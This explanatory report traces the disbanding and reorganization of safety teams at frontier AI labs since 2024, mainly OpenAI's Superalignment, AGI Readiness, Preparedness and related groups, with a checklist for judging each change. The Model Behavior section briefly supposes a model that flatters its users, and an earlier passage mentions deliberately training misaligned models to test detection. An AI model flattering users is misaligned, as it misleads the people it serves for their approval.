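# Disbanding and reorganization of safety and readiness teams at frontier AI labs since 2024

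## What do safety and readiness teams do, and what does it mean to disband one?

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some of their staff make models more capable or turn them into products, and others work on safety. Safety work addresses both what a model might do against its developers' wishes and how people might misuse it.

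Since 2024, several of these companies have dissolved or rearranged their safety teams. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October, and more changes followed there and at other labs. AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as an autonomous system better than people at most economically valuable work. Reporters usually describe such a team as "disbanded", and the companies usually reply that the work continues elsewhere in the organization. Both statements can be true, so judging a particular case requires knowing what the team did and which parts of it survived.

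### Four kinds of safety work

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company expected existing methods to fail on systems much smarter than people, because those methods depend on people being able to judge a model's output. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research at roughly human level, then run many copies of it. To get there, the researchers would use AI to help evaluate other AI on tasks too hard for people to assess, and automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in a model's internal workings. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected them.

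Testing for severe risks checks whether a model could help someone carry out, for example, a biological or cyber attack. OpenAI calls this work preparedness. Its Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Such testing recently produced preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming OpenAI model, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). The framework is OpenAI's written policy on which capability levels require which safeguards before release or further development.

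Policy and readiness research extends beyond the company itself. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former senior adviser for AGI readiness, used "readiness" to mean roughly how prepared a company and the world are to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely. For a time, his team included OpenAI's economic researchers. This work often produces advice rather than software, and Brundage said his advice was for the company's executives and board.

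Product safety work addresses the potential harms of a specific product before its release. In 2022, Microsoft's ethics and society team examined Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from text. The team found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. Its proposals included blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without adopting the proposals (*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*). Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

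These kinds of work also differ in how closely they are tied to releases. Exploratory safety research addresses open questions and has no fixed deliverable for any one release. Launch work consists of the tests, safeguards, and system card that a particular release needs. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its risks and how the lab tested for them. The Bing study was launch work. Superalignment was exploratory by design, and OpenAI described it as an addition to existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. Severe-risk testing includes both kinds of work. Running the cyber tests on Astra is launch work, but someone first has to work out what level of cyber skill would be dangerous, and that question isn't tied to a release date.

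The distinction between testing and research matters most when a company reassigns staff, because research can go undone without anyone noticing, whereas managers will notice a missing test when the model is due to ship.

### What "disbanded" can mean

This ambiguity predates the changes since 2024. Microsoft's ethics and society team peaked at roughly 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 the company cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told staff that the team was "evolving" and that more of its energy would go into individual product teams. About five months later, Platformer reported, Microsoft laid off the rest of the team, but it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said its overall investment in responsibility work was growing. In November 2023 Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team, sending most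 members to its generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023) said the move was meant to bring staff closer to the development of core products and technologies.

So a headline about a disbanded team can mean that people lost their jobs or that they changed managers. Like Meta, OpenAI has dispersed a team, moving all seven employees of its Mission Alignment team to other teams. It had set up the team in 2024 to promote its stated mission. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

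Employees can all keep the same tasks when their team is merged under another leader. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described one such merger in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relayed a Wired report, the safety teams now reported to Mia Glaese, whose new post covered both research and safety, with Saachi Jain under her as interim head of safety systems. At least at first, the change was in the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a team's priorities and judge its work.

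A company can also split a team by subject. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and assigned biological and cyber risk to senior staff inside existing teams. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Neither side disputes that the subjects have separate heads, so part of the disagreement is over whether a group arranged that way still counts as a team.

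The least visible change happens when a team's leader leaves and nobody replaces them. The company doesn't have to announce anything, and the team's name can stay on the organization chart for months. Something close to this happened to the Superalignment team before OpenAI dissolved it.

### A seven-part checklist

Since "disbanded" settles so little, it helps to put the same questions to every reorganization.

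1. People. How many worked on the team, how many stayed with the company, and how many of those still do the same work?
2. Mandate. What was the team's task, and did anyone inherit the whole of it? A company can reassign every employee and still leave a question with no owner.
3. Leader. Is there a person whose job is to argue for this work, and does that person have any standing with the executives who decide?
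4. Reporting line. Does the manager who judges the work also answer for a launch date?
5. Budget and computing power. Experiments on large models need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI. Researchers without them have to choose smaller questions.
6. Freedom to publish. Most labs have some form of publication review, a process for approving what their researchers may publish. Did the move make it stricter or looser?
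7. Power to delay a release. Could the team stop a launch, or only advise against one? Who can do so now?

Outsiders can rarely answer all seven questions. Names and job titles leak quickly, and departing leaders tend to announce that they are leaving. Companies mostly keep budgets private, and even the staff may not know whether a team can delay a release until somebody tries to do it.

### The checklist applied to Superalignment

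OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023, with a mandate to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within four years. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Sutskever also sat on the board, which gave the team a direct link to the top of the company. OpenAI said it planned to share the results broadly. The announcement gave the team no role in release decisions, the last item on the checklist, so it had little authority of this kind to lose.

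OpenAI drew attention by promising to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team had never received that computing power. His sources were half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment.

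How badly OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised, and one of Kahn's sources said that the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%. If a year's use of all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 equals 100 units, a promise of 20% in each of the four years would have given the team about 17 units over the ten months it existed. A promise of 5% a year would have given it about 4. The source also mentioned a version with 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth, which would have given the team less than 2 units before it closed.

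All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got anything close to 20%, so OpenAI did not meet the most generous reading of its promise. This does not by itself show that it broke the promise under the other readings, and the article gives no figure for what the team received. OpenAI pledged the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and expected many other teams to contribute. A defender of the company could therefore count other teams' work on the problem toward the pledge. Read literally, the pledge also extended past the team's disbanding, since it covered the four years from July 2023 to July 2027.

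OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between could ask for what the company called "flex" compute. According to Kahn's sources, leadership routinely rejected the team's flex requests, even though its total use never approached the promised level. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn. One source said the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, although it did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

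Five sources said that access to computing power got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and staff pressure brought Altman back. One said the problem had been there from the start. After Altman's return, Sutskever left the board, never came back to work and, according to people familiar with the team, no longer helped direct it, though he did not formally leave OpenAI until May 2024. Leike remained as co-leader, but the sources said only Sutskever had enough political capital to win the argument over computing power. Several items on the checklist had therefore changed six months before anyone described the team as disbanded.

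The team formally ended on 17 May 2024, within days of Sutskever's departure. Leike also resigned and publicly criticized the company's priorities, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). The company also said that this change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn reported that the roughly 25 remaining members learned of their reassignment only after Leike resigned. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI began integrating the team's work before telling its members that the team was ending, but neither account confirms this.

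Nobody reported layoffs, and in the terms used above this was a dispersal. John Schulman, another cofounder, became scientific lead for alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*, but he had left OpenAI by late August. Fortune (2024) listed him among departing safety researchers who included Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that the number of staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. His estimate covers a wider group than Superalignment, so it cannot show how many of the 25 stayed.

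The mandate also shifted. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike with a joint post that called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models then in development than on theoretical work for future ones, a move from exploratory research towards launch work. Axios reported that Brockman also said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, but that power belonged to OpenAI's leadership, not to the researchers it had just reassigned. OpenAI's alignment researchers continued to publish after the team was disbanded, so the break was less sharp in that respect.

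Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a problem all along. The history of the flex requests partly supports their view. A team outside the main research effort had to persuade executives with other priorities to give it chips, and it had only one person who could do that. But this history doesn't show that the researchers did better once they joined the main effort, where their requests for computing power would no longer appear under the name of a safety team.

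## What happened to OpenAI's AGI Readiness team in October 2024?

On Wednesday 23 October 2024, five months after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, Miles Brundage announced that he would leave the company that Friday and that the staff of his AGI Readiness team would move to other teams. He explained why in a long newsletter post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, and in a shorter message to colleagues, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* reprinted. OpenAI gave reporters a brief statement about him. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him, wrote her own farewell message later that year and testified about the team's end in May 2026. These accounts agree on most of the facts, but they don't support some of the conclusions reporters drew.

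### What the team did, and for whom

Brundage had spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a research scientist, then as head of policy research, and finally as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness. In that last job he began to distinguish between OpenAI's own readiness to handle increasingly powerful AI and the world's readiness to manage it, including by regulating OpenAI and other companies. He presented his conclusions about OpenAI's readiness to its executives and board. He addressed the world's readiness more through published research, and had come to think that it needed advocacy as well.

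Brundage credited the two teams he had led, Policy Research and then AGI Readiness, with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outside specialists try to make a model misbehave, and with leading work on the company's first several system cards. They also published research on the societal effects of language models, the regulation of frontier AI, and compute governance, which uses control over AI chips as a policy tool. Brundage did not say which team had done what. Red teaming and system cards are part of launching a model, so if AGI Readiness had still been doing them in October 2024, disbanding it would have disrupted preparations for the next release.

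The AGI Readiness team was probably not working on safety testing or current governance questions by October 2024. In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) wrote for Fortune that Brundage's job had narrowed over the years. He had once developed safety testing methods and studied current governance questions, but by the end, according to Meyer, he dealt only with how to handle a possible superhuman AGI.

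The staff's accounts of their last projects mostly fit that description. Brundage wrote that the team had been "fleshing out" a framework that sorts AI systems into levels of capability, and that he hoped to publish a paper on it with OpenAI. Campbell listed tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents, and digital sentience, or whether an AI system could have experiences of its own. She also said in court, according to the California news site Piedmont Exedra, that the team worried about concentrations of power, in which a few companies control a disproportionate share of AI capability. Until shortly before the announcement, the team also included a group of economic researchers under Pamela Mishkin.

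Most of this research was exploratory, and some of it was awkward for OpenAI. A team that studies how governments should regulate its employer, or whether a few firms hold too much power, can reach conclusions the employer dislikes even when no product is about to ship.

### Brundage's three reasons for leaving

Brundage wrote that he could not easily say which of his reasons mattered most.

He listed opportunity cost first. He lacked time for research he thought important, and he believed some of it would have more effect if he did it outside the industry. He also could not publish on everything he cared about, because OpenAI was so prominent and its reviewers examined its output from so many angles. He accepted that companies need some rules on publishing and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's, but he said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

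He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that being impartial about an organization is hard when you work with its people every day, and that outsiders are right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He thought the policy debate had too few voices independent of industry.

He also felt that he had done much of what he set out to do. He had already told the executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. He expected to work on the world's readiness more effectively from outside the company.

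In the post, Brundage did not attribute his departure to product pressures such as release dates, revenue or competition. He praised OpenAI's safety work, writing that he was excited to see the company "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes", and advised most people who had the chance to work there to take it. He also argued that companies and governments will not necessarily give safety enough attention by default, because private interests differ from those of society. Companies also can't easily verify one another's safety, so each may assume that its rivals are cutting corners and do the same. He added that he was not commenting specifically on OpenAI.

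Brundage's post may be gentler than his private views. He was still an employee when he published it, and he thanked Altman, among others, for commenting on drafts. OpenAI had also offered his next project funding, model credits and early access to new models, and had assured him that it would not review his work before publication. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

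Obsolete proposed a more calculated motive. A safety researcher who leaves in protest pressures the company, but also discourages other safety-minded people from joining it. Someone who believed that OpenAI could still change might therefore keep quiet so that such people would keep joining. As indirect evidence, the article cited Brundage's remark that culture matters especially at frontier AI companies, because regulation leaves so many decisions to the people who work there. It also quoted a social media user who doubted that Brundage had run out of things to tell the executives, and inferred that he had found they weren't listening.

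Both readings are possible, but there is little evidence for either. Almost any friendly farewell could be read as hiding a grievance. Brundage's remark about culture also has a simpler explanation, since he was advising readers on whether to work at OpenAI. The article's suggestion that his timing was related to OpenAI's reported plan to restructure as a for-profit company is also possible but has little support. The plan was in the news that month, and Brundage had voiced concern when OpenAI first created a for-profit arm in 2019. But he came to accept that arrangement at the time, and in 2024 he did not mention the new plan as a reason for leaving.

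Meyer suggested a more ordinary workplace explanation. OpenAI had hired a series of senior policy people, and two of them, Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, had already taken over some of Brundage's work on near-term policy. Now his economists were moving to a third. Meyer suggested that this might have finally led Brundage to leave, but noted that Brundage did not explicitly say so in his post. Brundage did not immediately respond to Meyer's request for comment. The sequence of events fits Meyer's explanation, but no one involved has confirmed it.

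The publishing limits were the only complaint about OpenAI that Brundage made openly, and some reporters overstated it. In Meyer's account, Brundage complained that OpenAI kept tightening its control over the content of his papers. Obsolete interpreted him as saying that the company policed his publications too harshly. Brundage described a more ordinary situation, in which a famous company had many reviewers and he wanted to publish more than they could clear. Reviewers might hold up a paper to protect a product, but they might equally be worried about lawsuits, regulators or the press, and he did not say which.

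### "Ready" and "on track to be ready"

Brundage asked in the post how OpenAI and the world were doing. His answer, the post's most quoted line, was that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world was not ready either.

He qualified this by adding that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial, and that whether the company and the world were on track to be ready when the time came was a different question. A lab may lack safeguards for a more powerful system it has not yet built and still be on course to have them in time.

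Brundage wrote that whether OpenAI was on course depended on how the culture of safety and security developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, how AI capabilities progressed and how hard safety turned out to be. He regarded recent additions to OpenAI's board as steps in the right direction, but he thought the remaining gaps were large enough that he expected to work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

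Brundage thought the term "AGI" suggested a single threshold, and he didn't expect progress to happen that way. He used "ready for AGI" as shorthand for readiness for increasingly capable AI, so a lab can be ready for this year's models but unprepared for those of two years later.

Press coverage left out most of these qualifications. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*, a report by CNBC, gave Brundage's statement without the distinction between being ready and being on track. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* went further and presented the statement as his reaction to his team's closure. In the post, he was answering a general question about the state of the industry and did not say whether OpenAI was right to close the team. His statement is therefore weak evidence about the closure,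 since by his account it would have been just as true if the team had continued.

### Where the staff and projects went

Brundage said that Mishkin's economic researchers would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, who had worked in the Biden and Obama White Houses, and that the rest of the staff would go to various other teams. Brundage was also working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team that Achiam was building and that OpenAI later dispersed.

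Brundage described the economists as a sub-team of AGI Readiness "until recently", so they had apparently left the team before the 23 October announcement. He did not say who decided to distribute the remaining staff, or whether that decision came before or after his own decision to leave, so it is unclear whether one led to the other.

OpenAI did not deny any of this. "We fully support Miles' decision to pursue his policy research outside industry," a spokesperson told CNBC, adding that the company was grateful for his contributions and would follow his work. The statement, as NBC DFW and Meyer quoted it, is only about Brundage. It includes no reason for ending the team and no assurance that its work would continue. In other cases, OpenAI commented on the teams themselves. It said in May 2024 that it was integrating Superalignment more deeply into its research, and in August 2026 it denied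 having disbanded Preparedness.

Brundage's list covers only the economists well. They kept their subject and gained a senior manager responsible for it. He named no teams for the others, as Meyer also pointed out. He said only that "some" of the projects would go to Achiam, and did not say what would happen to the rest.

### Who else left, and what they said

Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who had been at OpenAI since 2021, resigned in mid-November, about three weeks after Brundage. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* identified Brundage as his boss, so he was probably on the AGI Readiness team. He told colleagues that there was "no single main driver" of his decision, according to Data Center Dynamics. He said that he still had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which began with the board's attempt to fire Altman, and that these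 made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would do good in the long term. He also thought that OpenAI was well on the way to making AGI, but that he and others had gradually realized how hard it was to help make it go well. Neither outlet quoted him on the end of AGI Readiness.

Campbell had joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for the service through which other companies build on its models, and later moved to Brundage's policy research group. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* identified her as the former leader of the Policy Frontiers team. In a farewell message that she posted on the company's internal Slack and then published, she wrote that after Brundage's departure and the dissolution of AGI Readiness, she believed she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively elsewhere. She wrote that she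 was glad the company had supported a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", but that it broke her heart a little to see no place inside OpenAI to continue it.

Her message is the best evidence from the time of how the dissolution affected the work. She said that after the team was dissolved, she could find no other part of the company where her kind of research belonged. She did not claim that OpenAI had dismissed her or forbidden the research. Other members may have found such a place, and she may have judged the alternatives too harshly, but she knew the work and had a reason to look for somewhere to continue it.

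Campbell also wrote that she was unsettled by some of the changes over the past year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture. She urged her colleagues to remember that the mission was not simply to build AGI, and to take seriously the possibility that the current approach to safety would not be enough for far more powerful systems. Her reminder that OpenAI was not building just another tech product was the closest she came in 2024 to complaining about commercial priorities.

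She was more direct in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She testified that the company had been "very research-focused" when she joined but became more focused on products over time, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Managers had told her that OpenAI would dissolve the team and that its members could look for other jobs in the company. About half left instead, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026).

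That fraction is the only published figure for how many of the team stayed. Campbell gave it from memory eighteen months later, and it can't be converted to a headcount because nobody has published the team's size. It also isn't clear whether she was counting the economists. She testified under oath, but for the side suing OpenAI. She did not simply repeat Musk's case, though, and told the court that xAI, his own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge later dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI.

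In its coverage of Campbell's testimony, Piedmont Exedra reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both AGI Readiness and Superalignment. The date is wrong for Superalignment, which the company had dissolved in May of that year.

Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Steven Adler left OpenAI late in 2024 after four years there. He announced his departure the following January, calling the race towards AGI "a very risky gamble". He argued that even a lab that wanted to act responsibly would be under pressure from rivals who cut corners, which pushed everyone to speed up. Brundage had thanked Adler for comments on his post. But Nolan described Adler as a safety lead who had worked on product launches and long-term AI systems, without placing him on the AGI Readiness team, and Adler did not mention its closure in the remarks she quoted. He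 was one of the safety staff who left OpenAI, but this evidence doesn't show that the team's dissolution drove him out.

### Was it "another safety team"?

The word "disbands" in CNBC's headline is accurate. The team's head announced that its staff would go elsewhere, a former colleague called this a dissolution, and OpenAI did not contest that description.

The term "safety team" is looser. AGI Readiness did policy and readiness research, and Brundage distinguished policy research from "safety and security work" when he argued that policy research more often benefits from being done outside a company. The Decoder described the team as responsible for developing safeguards around advanced AI, which fits neither his account nor Campbell's. But advising a board on where its company is unprepared is safety work in the everyday sense, and Campbell's work on dangerous capabilities was close to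 what a preparedness team does. The headline misleads only readers who conclude that OpenAI had lost another group that aligned or tested its models.

The Decoder also cited critics who thought OpenAI either no longer expected advanced AI soon or was being irresponsible about safety. They did not mention the possibility that the company thought other teams could do the work. OpenAI might also have seen AGI Readiness as a group built around Brundage, with little reason to exist without him. But neither the company nor Brundage offered that defence, and OpenAI could have appointed someone to replace him.

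The change was small or can't be measured on several items of the seven-part checklist. None of the accounts mentions a budget, and a team that mainly wrote papers and gave advice needed far less computing power than Superalignment did. Neither Brundage nor Campbell claimed that the team could delay a release, so it had no such power to lose. On reporting lines, Brundage named two destinations, a chief economist and a team concerned with OpenAI's mission, neither of which was a product group. This differs from Meta's dispersal of its Responsible AI team. It is not public where the remaining AGI Readiness staff went or whether their new managers had launch dates to meet.

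Brundage expected to share his findings faster outside the industry. The publishing limits he objected to predated the team's closure, and none of the accounts shows whether the staff who stayed found it easier or harder to publish afterwards.

The clearest losses were the team's leader and part of its mandate. In his message to staff, Brundage recalled that some colleagues were sad to see him go because he had often been willing to raise concerns. They seemed to assume that speaking up was risky and that only certain people were in a position to do it. He thought they overestimated the risk and told them they had an obligation to speak up themselves. He may have been right about the risk, but an employee who raises a concern in a meeting lacks the standing of a senior adviser whose job is to brief the board.

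Brundage continued to work on whether the world was ready for AGI after he left, and the economists continued to study one part of that question inside OpenAI. Neither he nor the company named anyone to take over the question of whether OpenAI itself was ready. He could still assess that from outside, though he acknowledged that he would lose access to some information about the most advanced systems.

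## How did OpenAI reorganize its other safety groups?

AGI Readiness mostly did research and gave advice. OpenAI's other safety groups worked more directly on its models, testing them for dangerous capabilities, shaping how they answer people and preparing them for release. OpenAI reorganized these groups too, making many of the changes in July 2026.

The structure that OpenAI later took apart dated from late 2023. Dave Willner, its head of trust and safety, had stepped down that July, and the company gave up looking for a successor. It instead divided the trust and safety department's work among three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023), which relayed a report by The Information and a company blog post. Safety Systems would work on deploying advanced models safely. Preparedness would assess foundation models, the large general-purpose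 models behind products such as ChatGPT. The third team was Superalignment, which OpenAI had already announced.

The table lists the main changes after that, including those to two smaller groups, Model Behavior and Mission Alignment.

| Date | Group | Change | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Preparedness | Aleksander Madry moves to AI reasoning; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela takes over | No public dispute |
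| Reported April 2025 | Preparedness | Candela moves to healthcare; OpenAI puts safety governance under one committee | No public dispute |
| September 2025 | Model Behavior | The team reportedly joins the post-training group | No public dispute |
| February 2026 | Preparedness | OpenAI hires Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic | No public dispute |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | OpenAI ends the team and reassigns its six or seven members | Outlets differ on what the team did |
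| July 2026 | Safety Systems | Johannes Heidecke leaves; the safety teams move under a research executive | Critics question the merits, not the facts |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness | The Financial Times says OpenAI disbanded the team | OpenAI denies it |

### Preparedness before 2026

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in December 2023 to track and reduce catastrophic risks from frontier models, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The first version of the Preparedness Framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

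Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the team's first head. In July 2024 OpenAI removed him from the post without a public announcement and assigned him to work on AI reasoning. The Information reported that this happened days before a group of US senators wrote to Altman about safety concerns at the company. The letter therefore can't have caused the move, and Obsolete gives no other reason for it.

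A former senior employee told the newsletter that the reassignment was particularly alarming, because for a time nobody else working on safety at OpenAI had any real power. This is one anonymous person's view, but Kahn's sources similarly said that only Sutskever could win an argument over computing power for Superalignment. When a team's influence depends on one person's standing, the company can weaken the team by moving that person, even if everyone else stays and the mandate doesn't change.

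Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, ran the team day to day. Candela did not stay long either. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on an OpenAI team that applied AI to healthcare. He wrote that he had gone 11 years without contributing code and wanted to build things again, and he gave no sign of a disagreement. An OpenAI spokesperson said that he had been closely involved in writing the next version of the Preparedness Framework and would probably keep some role in preparedness.

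The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had recently put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", the internal committee that reviews risk findings and advises leadership on safeguards. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had chaired the committee for two months, and its leadership was to rotate in one-year terms. Preparedness work was now spread across several teams that dealt with capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations.

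This matters for the dispute of August 2026 because OpenAI was already describing Preparedness's work as spread over several teams more than a year before the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team and divided its work among existing ones. OpenAI did not say in 2025 that the team had ended, and the name survived. O'Brien's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* reports that OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 and identifies him as the team's head. The available accounts don't name a head for the roughly ten months between Candela's move and Scandinaro's hiring, so the team may have gone without one, or someone may have done the job with little publicity.

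Three people led Preparedness in less than three years, none for a full year. There was also turnover on the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in May 2024 to advise the board on critical safety decisions. Its original members included five senior staff besides Altman. By April 2025, only two of the five, the head of security and the chief scientist, still held the same or similar jobs. Madry had changed roles, and two others had left OpenAI: Lilian Weng, who led Safety Systems, and John Schulman, who led alignment research.

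Of the items on the checklist, the team's leader changed most before 2026. The mandate remained in a written policy, which OpenAI updated on the day Obsolete asked the company about Candela. The reporting line is harder to follow, even for some staff, according to a former employee. This person told the newsletter that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had done it, or who was working on it. The team's headcount and computing budget are not public for any of these dates, so it is unclear from the public record whether the work shrank as its leaders changed.

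### Model Behavior

The Model Behavior team shaped how OpenAI's models respond to users, including the models' tone and personality. In September 2025, OpenAI reportedly moved it into the post-training group. After a model has learned from a very large body of text, post-training teaches it to follow instructions and answer in a particular way.

This merger moved the team into a group that builds the models OpenAI ships. The case for doing so is stronger than for most safety teams. If a model flatters its users, for example, the remedy is usually to change its post-training, and researchers inside that group can make the change themselves. But the same group also has to produce a model that people enjoy using, and people often enjoy flattery. Before the merger, two managers might have argued about how agreeable a model should be, but afterwards the decision could fall to one manager who also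 has to deliver the model.

Joanne Jang, the team's founding leader, went on to run OpenAI Labs. *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, lists her among at least 11 senior people who left OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026. She therefore left within a year of the merger that ended the team's separate place in the organization. It is not publicly known whether the team's members still do the same work.

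### Mission Alignment

Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead a new team called Mission Alignment. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Mira Murati announced her resignation the same day, and two key researchers left with her, according to Platformer.

The Mission Alignment team's name led several outlets to confuse it with OpenAI's alignment research. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called the team "Superalignment's successor". TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) described its work as ensuring that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". That description fits alignment research but not the purpose that Platformer reported. Superalignment was a much larger technical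 team, whereas the seven or so members of Mission Alignment dealt with whether the company was pursuing its mission.

OpenAI still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, in July 2026, five months after Mission Alignment ended. This also shows that Mission Alignment was separate from the alignment research team. The loss of Mission Alignment was more like the loss of AGI Readiness than the loss of Superalignment.

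OpenAI confirmed to TechCrunch that it had given the team's members other roles. Çıtak (2026) wrote for Dataconomy that, according to a spokesperson, the "six or seven" employees would do similar work in those roles. He dated the disbanding to Wednesday 11 February, but that was the day the news came out, and Platformer wrote that the team had been disbanded "in recent weeks". Çıtak described the change as part of a wider shift in which OpenAI was integrating safety and mission-related functions into its research and product departments instead of keeping a dedicated support unit.

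The spokesperson's assurance is plausible for individuals, since a person who wrote about OpenAI's mission on one team can do so on another. But Mission Alignment existed to make the mission somebody's main responsibility, and it is unlikely to be that for any of the seven people on several teams whose managers have other priorities. OpenAI named no one to take over the team's mandate.

Achiam became chief futurist, and OpenAI has not said that he had any staff. In the second week of July 2026, he told colleagues that he was leaving the company after nine years of safety research there. When OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, Brundage arranged for some of its projects to go to Achiam, whose own team lasted about 16 months. Individual staff members may have continued some of the research, but with both teams and Achiam gone, outsiders can't trace the projects beyond the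 only handover that Brundage described.

### Safety Systems moves under research

Safety Systems was the group most closely tied to releases. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over the group in 2024, when Weng left. The Next Web listed his responsibilities as model alignment, reward systems that train models with explicit rules, and the preparedness evaluations for dangerous capabilities. So under him, Safety Systems included at least part of Preparedness's work.

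Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that Heidecke had told staff he was leaving. Before his departure, a merger had put the safety teams under Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment. Zeff, who wrote the story, had seen a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained this reorganization. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, was interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent replacement for Heidecke.

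Chen explained the change in his memo by saying that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because OpenAI was training models much faster and release cycles had become much shorter. This had led to "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a separate statement to Wired, he said that safety work should be integrated with frontier model development and have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

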